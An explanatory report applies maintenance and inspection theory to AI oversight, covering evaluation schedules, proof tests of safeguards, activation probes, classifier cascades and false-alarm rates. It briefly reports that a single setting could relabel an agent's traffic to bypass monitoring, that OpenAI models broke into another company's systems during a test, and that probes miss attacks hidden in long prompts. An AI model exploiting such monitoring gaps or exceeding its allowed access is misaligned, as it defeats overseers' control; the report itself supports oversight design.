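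| Days between inspections | Defects that end in a breakdown | Yearly cost of inspections | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6% | $15,600 | $21,700 |
| 21 | 16% | $5,200 | $14,800 |
| 60 | 37% | $1,800 | $19,100 |
| 180 | 68% | $600 | $29,200 |

Inspecting about every three weeks costs the least, even though one defect in six still ends in a breakdown. Weekly inspections would prevent most of those breakdowns, but the extra inspections would cost more than they save. The half-interval rule gives 30 days here, which would let 21% of defects through. The rule is meant for consistent warning intervals, but here they average 60 days and many are much shorter.

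For short intervals, the cheapest inspection interval T is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of the cost of an inspection to the extra cost of a breakdown. The plant should therefore inspect about twice as often if the extra cost of a breakdown quadruples or the cost of an inspection falls to a quarter.

A real inspection usually covers many parts at once. Song, Yousefi and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization of On-condition Thresholds for a System of Degrading Components*, model sealed units that suffer both gradual wear and sudden shocks, and whose failures go unnoticed until the next inspection. All components are inspected on the same date, so the best interval for the whole unit is a compromise that may suit some components badly. If an AI developer runs its tests for dangerous knowledge, coding errors and bias together once a quarter, that interval may likewise suit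 some of the tests badly.

Applying the delay-time model to AI requires estimates of k, F and the cost of a failure. Maintenance engineers who lack records often estimate delay times by asking, at each repair, how long ago someone could first have noticed the defect and how much longer the part would have lasted. After every incident, an AI company could try to answer the first question by running its current tests on saved versions of the system or on old production traffic. The cost of a failure is harder to estimate, because an average works for pump repairs, which happen often, but is a poor guide to a harm so severe that the company must not let it happen even once.

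### Proof tests for hidden failures

A seized standby pump gives no warning, so engineers can't set the test interval from a warning time w. They use the pump's unavailability instead, which is the share of time it would fail to start if needed. A scheduled test that exposes a hidden failure is called a proof test.

Suppose the standby pump fails at an average rate of λ times a year and staff test it every T years. When λT is small, the chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. The failure is equally likely to occur at any point between them, so on average it lasts half the interval before the test exposes it. The average unavailability is therefore about:

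λT × 1/2 = λT/2

If a backup pump fails 0.1 times a year and is tested yearly, it is broken for about 0.1 × 1/2 = 5% of the time on average. (The exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), where λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests, gives 4.8%.) Quarterly tests reduce this to 1.25%. If the main pump fails once every five years, the chance of losing both pumps in a given year is 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% with yearly tests, assuming their failures are unrelated.

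A proof test reveals failures only in the functions it exercises. Starting the standby pump for a minute doesn't show whether it can run for ten hours. Suppose the pump has 0.1 failures per year, the yearly test can reveal 90% of them, and the rest remain until an overhaul after ten years. The unavailability is then 0.09 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 10/2, or 4.5% + 5% = 9.5%. The rare failures that the test can't reveal contribute more than the other 90%, and testing monthly would not reduce their contribution.

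The formula also applies to the safeguards around an AI model. A classifier can stop receiving traffic from one product after a software change, or a rollback can stop working because someone deleted an old file. Nobody notices until a dangerous request arrives or the company needs the old version. If a safeguard breaks this way once a year and staff test it monthly, it will be out of action about 4% of the time.

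The formula applies to faults that arise at a rate λ between tests, so it does not fit a fault that has been in the model's weights since release.

### What replaces running hours

In place of running hours, the overseer of an AI system can count days, gains in capability, requests served or changes made.

**Calendar dates** are the easiest to enforce but have the weakest link to risk. Anthropic first set a three-month interval between evaluations for catastrophic risks. In October 2024 it reported finishing a round three days late. The delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

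The company accepted a longer T in return for a higher θ, which can be a sensible exchange. To use invented figures, two hurried tests might each catch 60% of dangerous capabilities. If their misses were independent, together they would catch 84%, about as many as one careful test that caught 85%. The hurried tests would often give an earlier result, but if both relied on the same weak prompts, the second would mostly repeat the misses of the first. Anthropic's explanation concerns the quality of the test and includes no estimate of how quickly a model could become dangerous, which is what w would measure.

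The intervals set by law are also round numbers. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of those models. The summary is due "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). This schedule covers only reporting, and the developer decides how often to test. Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly third-party audit of whether the developer has complied with the law.

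The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also sets a maximum interval between risk assessments. According to the law firm BCLP, the code calls for one at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is concern about the company's safety framework or whether the company is following it. A year is a familiar period for audits and accounts, but nothing in these requirements ties it to how fast an AI risk develops.

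**Growth in capability** is more closely tied to the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met this standard after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The company counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure of their effect.

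Tests scheduled by capability growth become more frequent when progress speeds up. Anthropic's later policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years, or between seven and eight months. If progress doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the fourfold increase would take under four months. A test fixed at six months would come before the fourfold increase at the first pace and after it at the second.

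The safety buffer in Anthropic's original policy was a kind of warning interval. It put a sixfold increase in effective compute between what a test could rule out and the dangerous level. Testing at every fourfold increase would always put one test inside that buffer, while two would require testing at every increase of √6, or about 2.4 times. But the company admitted in 2024 that it could not predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques, and that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish it. Without a reliable estimate of the warning interval w, scheduling tests by a well-chosen measure can't guarantee a test in time.

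**Growth in use** matters because the same fault does more damage in a busier system. Suppose a faulty update makes an assistant give one dangerous answer in every 10 million requests. If the assistant handles a million requests a day and a test every 30 days always finds the fault, the fault lasts 15 days on average and produces 1.5 dangerous answers. If traffic grows tenfold, the same schedule allows 15 dangerous answers, and the operator would have to test every three days to keep the number at 1.5. New kinds of use can matter more than volume, as when a company lets a question-answering assistant start sending payments.

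**Event-triggered tests** suit the many AI faults that begin with a change, as those in Claude Code did. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that under the EU code a developer carries out the full risk process before major decisions, such as releasing a model or significantly updating it. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, adds that the code requires lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems as such, so it is less clear whether a change to the instructions or tools around a model would count as a significant update.

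Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires reports both on a schedule and after certain events. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskiest models it uses internally. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Each Risk Report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A change that triggers no separate analysis could therefore go unreported for about seven months, although the company may well have tested it sooner.

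Triggers also have weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues point out that many are visible only inside the company, so outside evaluators depend on it to report them promptly and honestly. Others, such as a serious incident, occur only after harm has been done. Small changes may also add up to a large one without any of them triggering a test. A calendar date is therefore still useful to limit how long a system can go without a test.

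### R-BED and the lifetime of evidence

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a way to combine these clocks. His method for deciding whether an AI system may operate treats each test result as evidence about one exact configuration, including the model, instructions, tools, permissions and data. The evidence has a review date and a list of the components on which it depends. Four activities keep it up to date:

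| Activity | When it happens | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When evidence or permission to operate reaches the end of its validity | Whether both are still current |
| Continuous monitoring | From all the time to monthly, depending on priority | Whether a signal has crossed a preset threshold |
| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly, depending on priority | Whether safeguards and monitors still work under realistic failure |
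| Event-triggered reassessment | After a change, an incident, a near miss or an expansion of the system's authority | Whether particular evidence still holds |

The separation is useful because one activity can't replace another. A monitor may raise no alarm because the system is healthy or because the monitor has stopped working. A scheduled test of the monitor distinguishes the two, just as a proof test shows whether a standby pump works or has seized.

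The method also limits how much to retest. It rates each component as critical, relevant or peripheral to each item of evidence, and each change as a patch, minor or major. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor change calls for a retest, and a patch calls only for human review. A patch to a relevant component has no effect on the evidence. In Srivastava's invented example of an agent that issues refunds, a major model update invalidates the evidence that the system blocks excessive refunds, but leaves one of the four items of evidence unaffected.

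These labels can be wrong. In the refund example, a small edit to the agent's instructions is labeled as affecting none of the evidence. Yet in Claude Code, adding an instruction about the length of responses made the model's code worse. Srivastava also acknowledges that the method has no rule for small patches that accumulate, and leaves adopters to set a limit.

The suggested frequencies depend mainly on how severe the harm could be and how good the safeguards and evidence are. At the highest priority, staff would check signals daily, review them weekly, retest safeguards monthly and renew permission to operate at least every 90 days. At the lowest, they would check signals monthly and do the rest yearly. Srivastava calls these figures illustrative defaults, and nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions. An operator that knew how often its safeguards failed could use λT/2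 to calculate a retest interval instead of using the default.

### Evaluators who stay inside the laboratory

Before each outside evaluation can begin, the two sides negotiate a contract, the company vets the evaluators and sets up their access, and the evaluators learn how its systems work. Charnock and colleagues propose doing most of this work once, by giving independent evaluators continuous access, similar to an employee's, to a developer's systems, staff and documents. They recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Maintenance theory supports the proposal, because doing the setup once would lower the cost of each inspection, and in the delay-time model a lower cost per inspection justifies a shorter interval.

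The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They can't watch every valve, so they still carry out inspections in the sense used here, but they can start one on the day something changes.

Two short engagements give some evidence that the approach can work for AI. In March 2026 one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally. METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring. It described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI after its models broke into another company's systems during a test. They planned two days on site but needed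 six, and they still could not query the model involved.

Both cases show that inside access can reveal things that outside tests would probably miss, but neither lasted long enough to show whether a permanent team would keep finding faults or find them sooner than repeated visits would.

Developers have to supply managed devices, supervised workspaces and staff time, and they risk exposing trade secrets. Few organisations are qualified to do the work, so evaluators who base themselves at one laboratory may have to give up testing models before release elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh these drawbacks, but they estimate neither.

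Where a permanent team isn't possible, they suggest periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events. They also discuss unannounced visits, which give a company less chance to prepare. Irregular timing adds little to the average delay between a new fault and the next visit. With a visit at the end of every 13-week quarter, that delay averages 6.5 weeks. With one visit at a random time in each quarter, it averages about 7.6 weeks, although the longest possible gap between visits doubles to nearly six months.

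A permanent team may also lose its independence. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years, or who hope for more work from it, have reasons to soften their findings. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the evaluators, requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest, and having colleagues based elsewhere check the findings. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with the developer, similar to the one-year restriction on some senior US bank examiners. But with rotation, each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems, and knowledge of those systems is much of the reason for having a permanent team.

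Control over publication also matters. In the OpenAI investigation, the company could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the final say over their reports, and developers to have only a narrow right to remove sensitive details. Without such an arrangement, a team could find a fault within days and the public might still never learn of it.

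## When continuous sensing is worth its cost

A permanent sensor costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. An owner who already tests on a schedule should compare that cost with the losses that the sensor would prevent and the tests would not.

### The break-even test

Suppose a machine would fail λ times a year if nobody caught its faults, and each failure costs L more than a planned repair. The existing tests catch a share d₀ of faults in time, and adding a sensor raises that share to d₁. The sensor costs S a year, including its purchase price spread over its working life. It raises n false alarms a year, each of which costs a to investigate, and it lets the owner drop tests that cost K a year. Sensing pays when:

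λ × L × (d₁ − d₀) > S + n × a − K

As an illustration, take a machine with 0.01 failures a year and a loss of $5 million each time. A sensor that raises the detection rate from 40% to 70% is worth:

0.01 × $5,000,000 × 0.30 = $15,000 a year

The sensor costs $6,000 a year, each false alarm costs $4,000, and the owner keeps all the existing tests. With one false alarm every two years, the owner gains 15,000 − 6,000 − 2,000 = $7,000 a year. With three a year, the owner loses $3,000 a year. The owner breaks even at 2.25 false alarms a year, so whether the sensor is worth buying can depend on its alarm setting.

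The gain in detection is easy to overestimate because it includes only faults that the tests miss. A sensor that catches half of all faults would raise the total from 40% to 70% if it caught half of the faults that the tests miss. If it instead caught every fault that the tests already catch and few others, the total would be only 50%. That gain would be worth $5,000 a year, which is less than the sensor costs, even with no false alarms.

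Owners can rarely measure this gain. *Key Elements to Contextualize AI-Driven Condition Monitoring Systems towards Their Risk-Based Evaluation* (Dadfarnia and Sharp, 2022) reports that measuring how well a monitoring system prevents losses is difficult and has no standard procedure. An owner of 50 of the machines in the example would have one failure every two years on average, and would need decades of records to tell a 40% detection rate from a 70% one.

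### How wear, errors and delays change the benefit

A sensor's value also depends on how the machine wears out. *The influence of practical factors on the benefits of condition-based maintenance* (De Jonge, Teunter and Tinga, 2017) compares replacing a part at a fixed age with replacing it once a continuous sensor shows wear past a chosen limit.

In *Maintenance Policies for Non-repairable Components* (2022), de Jonge considers a part whose wear grows in random jumps. The part fails when wear reaches 1, which takes one unit of time on average. A breakdown costs 1 and a planned replacement costs 0.2, so letting every part fail would cost 1 per unit of time, while replacing every part just before it failed would cost 0.2, the lowest possible cost. The best policy with a sensor costs substantially less than the best policy of replacing parts at a fixed age. With the sensor, the part is replaced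 once wear reaches a limit set well below the failure level, because a single jump could take the wear past both.

Continuous sensing helps most when wear is moderately unpredictable. If all parts wear at the same steady rate, a fixed schedule works as well as a sensor. If most failures come from one sudden large jump in wear, neither policy prevents them. Continuous sensing also helps less when a breakdown costs either far more or only slightly more than a planned replacement. If it costs far more, the owner can replace parts so often that few fail under either policy. If it costs only slightly more, replacing parts early saves little.

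Setup time, the delay between ordering a replacement and carrying it out, reduces the benefit of continuous sensing because the owner has to decide before seeing the latest readings. Once the delay is as long as the best fixed replacement age, the sensor has no advantage. Small measurement errors do little harm, but with large ones the owner may do better to ignore the readings. Uncertainty about the level of wear at which a part fails makes both sensor-based and fixed-age replacement less effective, and the effect is larger for sensor-based replacement. This is a concern for deployed AI, which often has no agreed failure level.

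These results were calculated from assumed costs and wear patterns, and they leave out the price of the sensor. They also compare sensing with replacement at a fixed age. A plant that already takes monthly vibration readings gets some of the benefit of sensing, so it would gain less from a permanent sensor.

### Gas in transformer oil

Owners of power transformers use both inspection and sensing. A transformer changes the voltage of an electricity supply. Its windings have paper insulation and sit in a tank of mineral oil. Faults break down the paper and the oil, which releases gases that dissolve in the oil. Engineers have measured these gases since the 1960s, and they call the method dissolved gas analysis. McGrail, in *Dissolved Gas Analysis for transformer health management*, gives the typical signs:

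| Fault | Gases in the oil |
|---|---|
| Overheated paper insulation | Carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide |
| Oil overheated by a loose or failing connection | Methane, ethane, ethylene and acetylene, in proportions that depend on the temperature |
| Partial discharge (small sparks that do not cross the whole insulation) | Mostly hydrogen, with some methane |
| Arcing | Hydrogen and acetylene in similar amounts |

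The proportions of the gases identify a fault better than their amounts do. Engineers often use a chart called the Duval triangle to diagnose the fault from these proportions. But the chart gives a diagnosis even for a healthy transformer (Walker, Al Rashdan and Agarwal, 2022, *Transformer Health Monitoring Using Dissolved Gas Analysis*), so engineers need other evidence of a fault before they use it.

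A utility usually sends a sample of transformer oil to a laboratory at least once a year, while an online monitor fitted to the transformer takes a reading at least every few hours. Either method must measure each gas to within about 15% for a diagnosis. When an engineer divides one gas reading by another, the errors add up, so a 15% uncertainty in each reading gives a 30% uncertainty in the ratio. Laboratories routinely check their accuracy against standard samples. The accuracy of monitors is less certain, and some have average errors nearer 50% in the field. *Comparison of online and lab DGA methods for condition assessment* says it is still unclear whether monitor readings are reliable and agree with laboratory results.

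Accuracy is harder to achieve in early detection because a new fault produces little gas. Transformer Technology, a trade publication, advises against diagnosing a fault from concentrations below five or ten times the instrument's detection limit. But an inaccurate monitor can still give a useful warning if its errors are consistent. If it always reads 20% too high, its reading still doubles when the hydrogen doubles.

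McGrail, who works on monitoring technology at Doble Engineering, gives two examples, both successes. Hydrogen in a transformer in Greece had been stable at about 15 parts per million for years, until a simple two-gas monitor showed it doubling within hours. Laboratory tests confirmed the reading and suggested overheating. The owner fitted a monitor that measured more gases, kept the transformer running until the next opportunity to switch it off, and then found and repaired several loose connections.

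The other example is a new transformer in the southern United States, which began producing gas within hours of being switched on. Acetylene rose from zero to six parts per million in a day, and the operator shut the transformer down. Laboratory samples confirmed the monitor's readings, and the gases indicated a fault hotter than 700°C. If a fault like this gave two days of warning, a yearly sample would have about a one in 180 chance of falling within those two days.

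As a rough guide, one laboratory analysis costs about $100, while upkeep of an online monitor can cost from $1,000 to over $4,000 a year on top of the purchase price. An owner who replaced twelve samples a year with one would save only $1,100. The stronger financial case for online monitoring is that it can prevent failures and keep an old transformer in service for longer. If a new transformer costs $500,000 and the owner borrows at 4%, postponing the purchase by a year saves $20,000 in interest.

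It therefore makes sense to use the online reading to trigger a laboratory test, which is more accurate and costs about $100. This also reduces the cost of a false alarm (*a* in the break-even test), since the operator does not have to switch off a healthy transformer because of one bad reading. When a fault is developing too quickly to wait for a laboratory, engineers can use a portable analyser on site.

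Periodic sampling can also lead to continuous monitoring. Under a guide from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, moderately high gas levels put a transformer on "watch", which means the owner should take samples more often or fit an online monitor. Walker and colleagues applied the guide to five years of online readings from a nuclear plant. One transformer was at "warning", the level above "watch", for much of that time because methane was building up too quickly. They note that the guide's limits come from manual samples and may be stricter than necessary for continuous monitoring. The plant also kept a yearly laboratory test for a chemical that shows how far the transformer's paper insulation has aged, which the online monitor did not measure.

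### The computing cost of monitoring AI

Repeating an AI evaluation is cheap. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day and its operator runs 2,000 test prompts every week. If a test prompt costs as much as an average request, the evaluation adds 2,000/7,000,000, or about 0.03%, to the computing bill. Long tasks and human graders cost more, but the operator doesn't have to run more tests as the number of users grows. Reading all production traffic does become more expensive with more users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that using a comparably capable language model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of the service.

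Smaller monitoring models need less computation, and probes need even less. For each token (a word or part of a word), a model calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The model has to calculate them anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate monitoring model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

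The effect on a working service is larger than that ratio suggests, because the probe's scores have to arrive before the user sees the text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for a probe that detects help with cyberattacks. The model ran on four graphics processors (GPUs), and the probe either shared one of them or ran alone on a fifth. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 very simple classifiers at once. The table compares both papers' results with those for the separate models that Anthropic used in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

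| Monitor | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Separate models that check inputs and outputs (*Constitutional Classifiers*) | 23.7% more computing |
| Probe that shares a GPU with the model, 64 users (Alfano and colleagues) | 4.8% less output |
| Probe on an additional GPU, 64 users (Alfano and colleagues) | 0.6% less output |
| 1,000 simple classifiers (Spanioli and David) | 2–3% less output |

The 0.6% figure excludes the cost of the fifth GPU. Five GPUs produce 99.4% of what four did without monitoring, so output per GPU falls by about 20%, unless several copies of the model can share the extra one. Running the monitoring on a GPU the model already uses avoids that expense, but it raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The 1,000 classifiers need little computation partly because they are simple, and their average accuracy across 24 tasks was about 80%.

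Only the organisation that runs the model can use a probe with so little extra computation. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tested probes on conversations from small models by feeding the text through a separate 32-billion-parameter model to get activations. The extra pass through the larger model removes much of the saving in computation. A company that uses a model through another firm's service usually has only the text, so it would also have to run a second model to get activations.

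A monitor that adds only a small percentage to the cost of running a model can still cost more than it saves. Suppose a company spends $20 million a year on running a model, and misuse would cause two incidents a year, at $1 million each, if nothing stopped it. A monitor that raised the share of incidents prevented from 50% to 80% would save 2 × $1,000,000 × 0.30 = $600,000 a year. If it reduced the model's output by 4.8%, making up the loss would cost about $1 million, which is more than the $600,000 saved. If it instead added 1% to the bill, it would cost $200,000 and leave $400,000 to cover false alarms and staff.

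### Screening everything cheaply first

As with the transformers, an operator can use a frequent measurement that uses few resources to decide when to run a more thorough one. Cunningham and colleagues call this a cascade. In their system, a probe scores every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. In a month-long trial on production traffic from December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

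If the classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, and a screen uses c units and passes on a share e of conversations to the classifier, the average compute per conversation is c + e. An earlier version used a small language model as the screen. It used about a third as much compute as the classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, with the screen accounting for 77% of it. A probe uses almost no compute, so if it passes on 5.5% of traffic, the average is about 0.055. That is about one-eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

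They report that the final system uses 3.5% as much compute as their previous classifiers. If those classifiers added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the new system adds a little under 1%. This estimate is rough because the two papers used different models.

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, instead use the probe to classify the clear cases, both positive and negative, and send only the uncertain ones to a language model. Their cascade made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in the results was large.

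A cascade cannot catch harmful conversations that the probe confidently scores as safe. In the same study, one type of probe, trained on short prompts, missed 88% of attacks placed in very long ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%. A better probe design missed 3%. An operator can set the probe to forward more traffic to the next stage, but that helps only if the missed attacks receive at least moderately high scores.

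The cheaper monitor is also sometimes the more accurate one. In long sessions where a model used tools, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a language model, Kimi K3, caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. On single requests, the language models tested did better than the probe at low false alarm rates. The operator has to compare the two kinds of monitor on its own traffic before deciding which should check the other.

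Training a probe also takes computing up front. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) gives a break-even formula for a monitor that saves computing by stopping AI agents whose task is going to fail. If C is the computing used up front, and the monitor saves s and uses m on each task, it breaks even after C/(s − m) tasks. Suppose C equals the computing for 10,000 tasks, and the monitor saves 5% of a task's computing and uses 1%. It breaks even after 10,000/0.04 = 250,000 tasks. If it used 5% or more, it would never break even.

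The time to break even matters because a probe depends on the internal workings of one version of a model, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out. A company that replaced its model after 200,000 tasks might have to pay for a new probe before the old one had paid for itself.

### Reading a sample

An operator can detect a gradual decline in quality by reading a small random sample of its traffic. One percent of a million daily conversations is 10,000. If 2% of those contain an error, the standard error of the estimated error rate is √(0.02 × 0.98/10,000), or 0.14 percentage points, so the operator would easily notice a rise to 3%.

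Reading a 1% sample is much weaker against rare harm. Suppose ten of the million daily conversations are dangerous, and the monitor recognises 90% of the dangerous ones it reads. The chance of finding at least one in a day is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.9)¹⁰, or about 9%. Over 30 days it rises to 93%, but by then 300 dangerous conversations have taken place, and the operator can expect to have found two or three. If the monitor reads the sample at the end of each day, it finds even those too late to stop them.

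An operator can sample more heavily where a failure would do more harm. It might read every session where the model can make payments and 1% of ordinary conversations. To estimate the total number of problems, it would count each one found in the 1% sample as 100. A random sample is also useful alongside a cascade because it includes conversations the probe did not flag, which can reveal what the probe misses.

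### Reviewers' time and users' privacy

People often have to decide what to do about an alarm. If a monitor flags 0.05% of a million daily conversations, people have 500 to review each day. At ten minutes each, that takes 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. The operator can instead refuse flagged requests automatically, but then some users will have harmless requests refused by mistake.

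The break-even test leaves out privacy, which has no agreed price. People discuss illnesses, legal disputes and company secrets with AI systems, and many would object to a stranger reading those conversations. A probe intrudes less than staff review because it can score a conversation without anyone storing or reading it. A cascade reduces the number of conversations that reach a reviewer. Summaries from a tool such as Clio expose less about each user, but an operator cannot use them to stop a particular attack.

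The loss of privacy is also uneven. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their classifiers did, so a chemist may face more scrutiny than someone asking for recipes, whereas random sampling is equally likely to select a request from either.

Even a probe that stores nothing may need users' data for training. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on 52,387 conversations, more than half of them from deployment. They also had synthetic attacks, but they found deployment data harder to classify, and adding it improved the probe's coverage. Kramár and colleagues removed personal information from the user traffic they used, which reduces the intrusion but does not give users a choice.

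### How much traffic to monitor

The main argument for monitoring all traffic is that a monitor can respond to an attack as it happens, while an evaluation covers only situations someone thought to test. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on their model, and their probe reduced the share of all attempts that succeeded unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. The argument is stronger when the potential harm is severe. If misuse had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, raising the detection rate by 30 percentage points would be worth $3 million a year.

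A weakness of this argument is that the result depends on a probability the operator has almost no data to estimate. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the gain would be worth $300,000. An overseer could also justify nearly any amount of monitoring by assuming a large enough disaster.

Attackers also adapt. The replayed attacks came from a program that had no feedback from the probe, yet 16 of 88 harmful behaviours had at least one attack that got through. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Cunningham and colleagues have better evidence, because people spent about 1,700 hours attacking their system and found only one serious weakness. But that system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas in cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often make very similar requests.

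When monitors are cheap to run, an operator may also look for too many things. If each of 1,000 classifiers wrongly flagged 0.05% of conversations, independently of the others, together they would wrongly flag 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 39%, of all conversations. Nobody could review that many, and a large share of users would come under suspicion.

Screening all traffic is worth its cost only for the few harms that are severe and that an operator can stop during a conversation. Random samples are enough to track ordinary quality, and scheduled evaluations can cover abilities that rarely appear in real use.

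### Models that the developer cannot monitor

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer has no access to the traffic. The developer can supply a monitor with the model, and a company that runs the model for its staff may choose to use it, but someone who wants to misuse the model can leave the monitor out. No monitor is worth its cost in that case, because it would not help detect that person's misuse.

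This also reduces the value of monitoring other models. If a user whose request is blocked can get the same help from a downloaded model, the monitor has detected the misuse without preventing the harm. The gain in the break-even test should include only the prevention of harm that the user could not easily cause another way.

A developer can keep testing an open-weight model after release and warn people about faults, but it cannot withdraw the copies people already have. It therefore has more reason to spend money on evaluations before release. It can also first offer the model through its own servers for a few months and study the production traffic while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

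## Where to set the alarm, and what false alarms cost

Most monitors produce a number, such as a temperature or a score for how suspicious a conversation looks, and someone has to choose the threshold that raises an alarm. Readings from healthy and faulty cases usually overlap, so no threshold separates them completely. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also flags more healthy cases.

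Suppose healthy machines' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and faulty machines' scores follow the same curve centred on 3. A threshold of 2 catches 84% of faults and wrongly flags 2.3% of healthy machines. Raising the threshold to 3 cuts false alarms to 0.13% of healthy machines, but catches only 50% of faults. Changing the threshold improves one figure and worsens the other, whereas a better sensor would move the two curves further apart and improve both.

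The best threshold depends on costs. In the break-even test for buying a sensor, *a* was the cost of investigating a false alarm and *L* the extra loss from a failure. If true alarms also cost *a* to investigate and always prevent the loss, an alarm is worth raising whenever the chance of a fault exceeds *a/L*. With the earlier figures of $4,000 and $5 million, that is 0.08%, or one real fault in 1,250 alarms. This threshold holds only if people investigate the 1,250th alarm as carefully as the first.

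### Rare harm and the base rate

The base rate is the share of all cases that are really faulty. When it is very low, even a monitor with a small false alarm rate raises mostly false alarms. As an illustration, take an AI service with 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Each day it raises:

- 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms
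- 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Its precision, the share of alarms that point to a real fault, is 9/10,009, or about 0.09%. Reviewing the alarms at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours a day, full-time work for more than 200 people.

In general, if p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate:

precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When p is tiny, the false alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate d. Raising d to 100% would add one true alarm a day, while halving f would remove 5,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be true, f would have to fall more than 1,000-fold, to about 9 in 10 million. A test set of 10,000 harmless prompts would be too small to confirm such a low rate, because even a monitor with a false alarm rate 100 times higher would probably flag at most one of them.

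### A second check

A cascade can remove most of these false alarms. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it keeps 9 × 0.9 ≈ 8 true alarms and 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false ones. Precision rises from 0.09% to about 45%, but the cascade misses roughly one more conversation a day than the first monitor alone. One person could review the remaining 18 alarms in three hours.

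Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that 5% of the first monitor's 10,000 false alarms come from conversations that always mislead both monitors, such as a novelist's questions about poisons. The second monitor then also flags those 500 and about 10 of the rest, so 510 false alarms remain instead of 10. Even at 1%, 110 would remain. Two monitors are likely to make the same errors if developers trained them on the same examples or built them from the same model. A human reviewer who can see the first monitor's score may also repeat its errors.

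Shared misses have the opposite effect in this arrangement. If both monitors miss the same harmful conversation, the second does not lose any of the nine that the first one caught. But an operator who acts on an alarm from either monitor catches nothing extra by adding a second one that misses the same conversations. Designers therefore need to know which errors the two monitors share, and they can't learn this from a single figure for how often the monitors agree.

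### What deployed classifiers flag

Published figures for AI monitors are closer to the first stage of this example than to the second. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that its classifiers increased refusals of production traffic by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of about 5,000 conversations. That is roughly 19 more refusals, too few to distinguish from chance. The later cascade by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05%.

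At 10 million conversations a day, these rates would mean 38,000 and 5,000 refusals a day. Some of the refused conversations may have been harmful, so the refusals may not all be false alarms. But if only one conversation in a million is harmful, at most 10 of the 5,000 refusals can be correct.

Research papers often report detection at much higher false alarm rates, such as the 5% that Alfano and colleagues allowed. At that rate, a service with 10 million sessions a day would have 500,000 false alarms a day. Results at 5% are useful for comparing two monitors, but an operator needs to know how many attacks each one catches at a false alarm rate the operator can handle. The two monitors may rank differently at 0.05% than at 5%.

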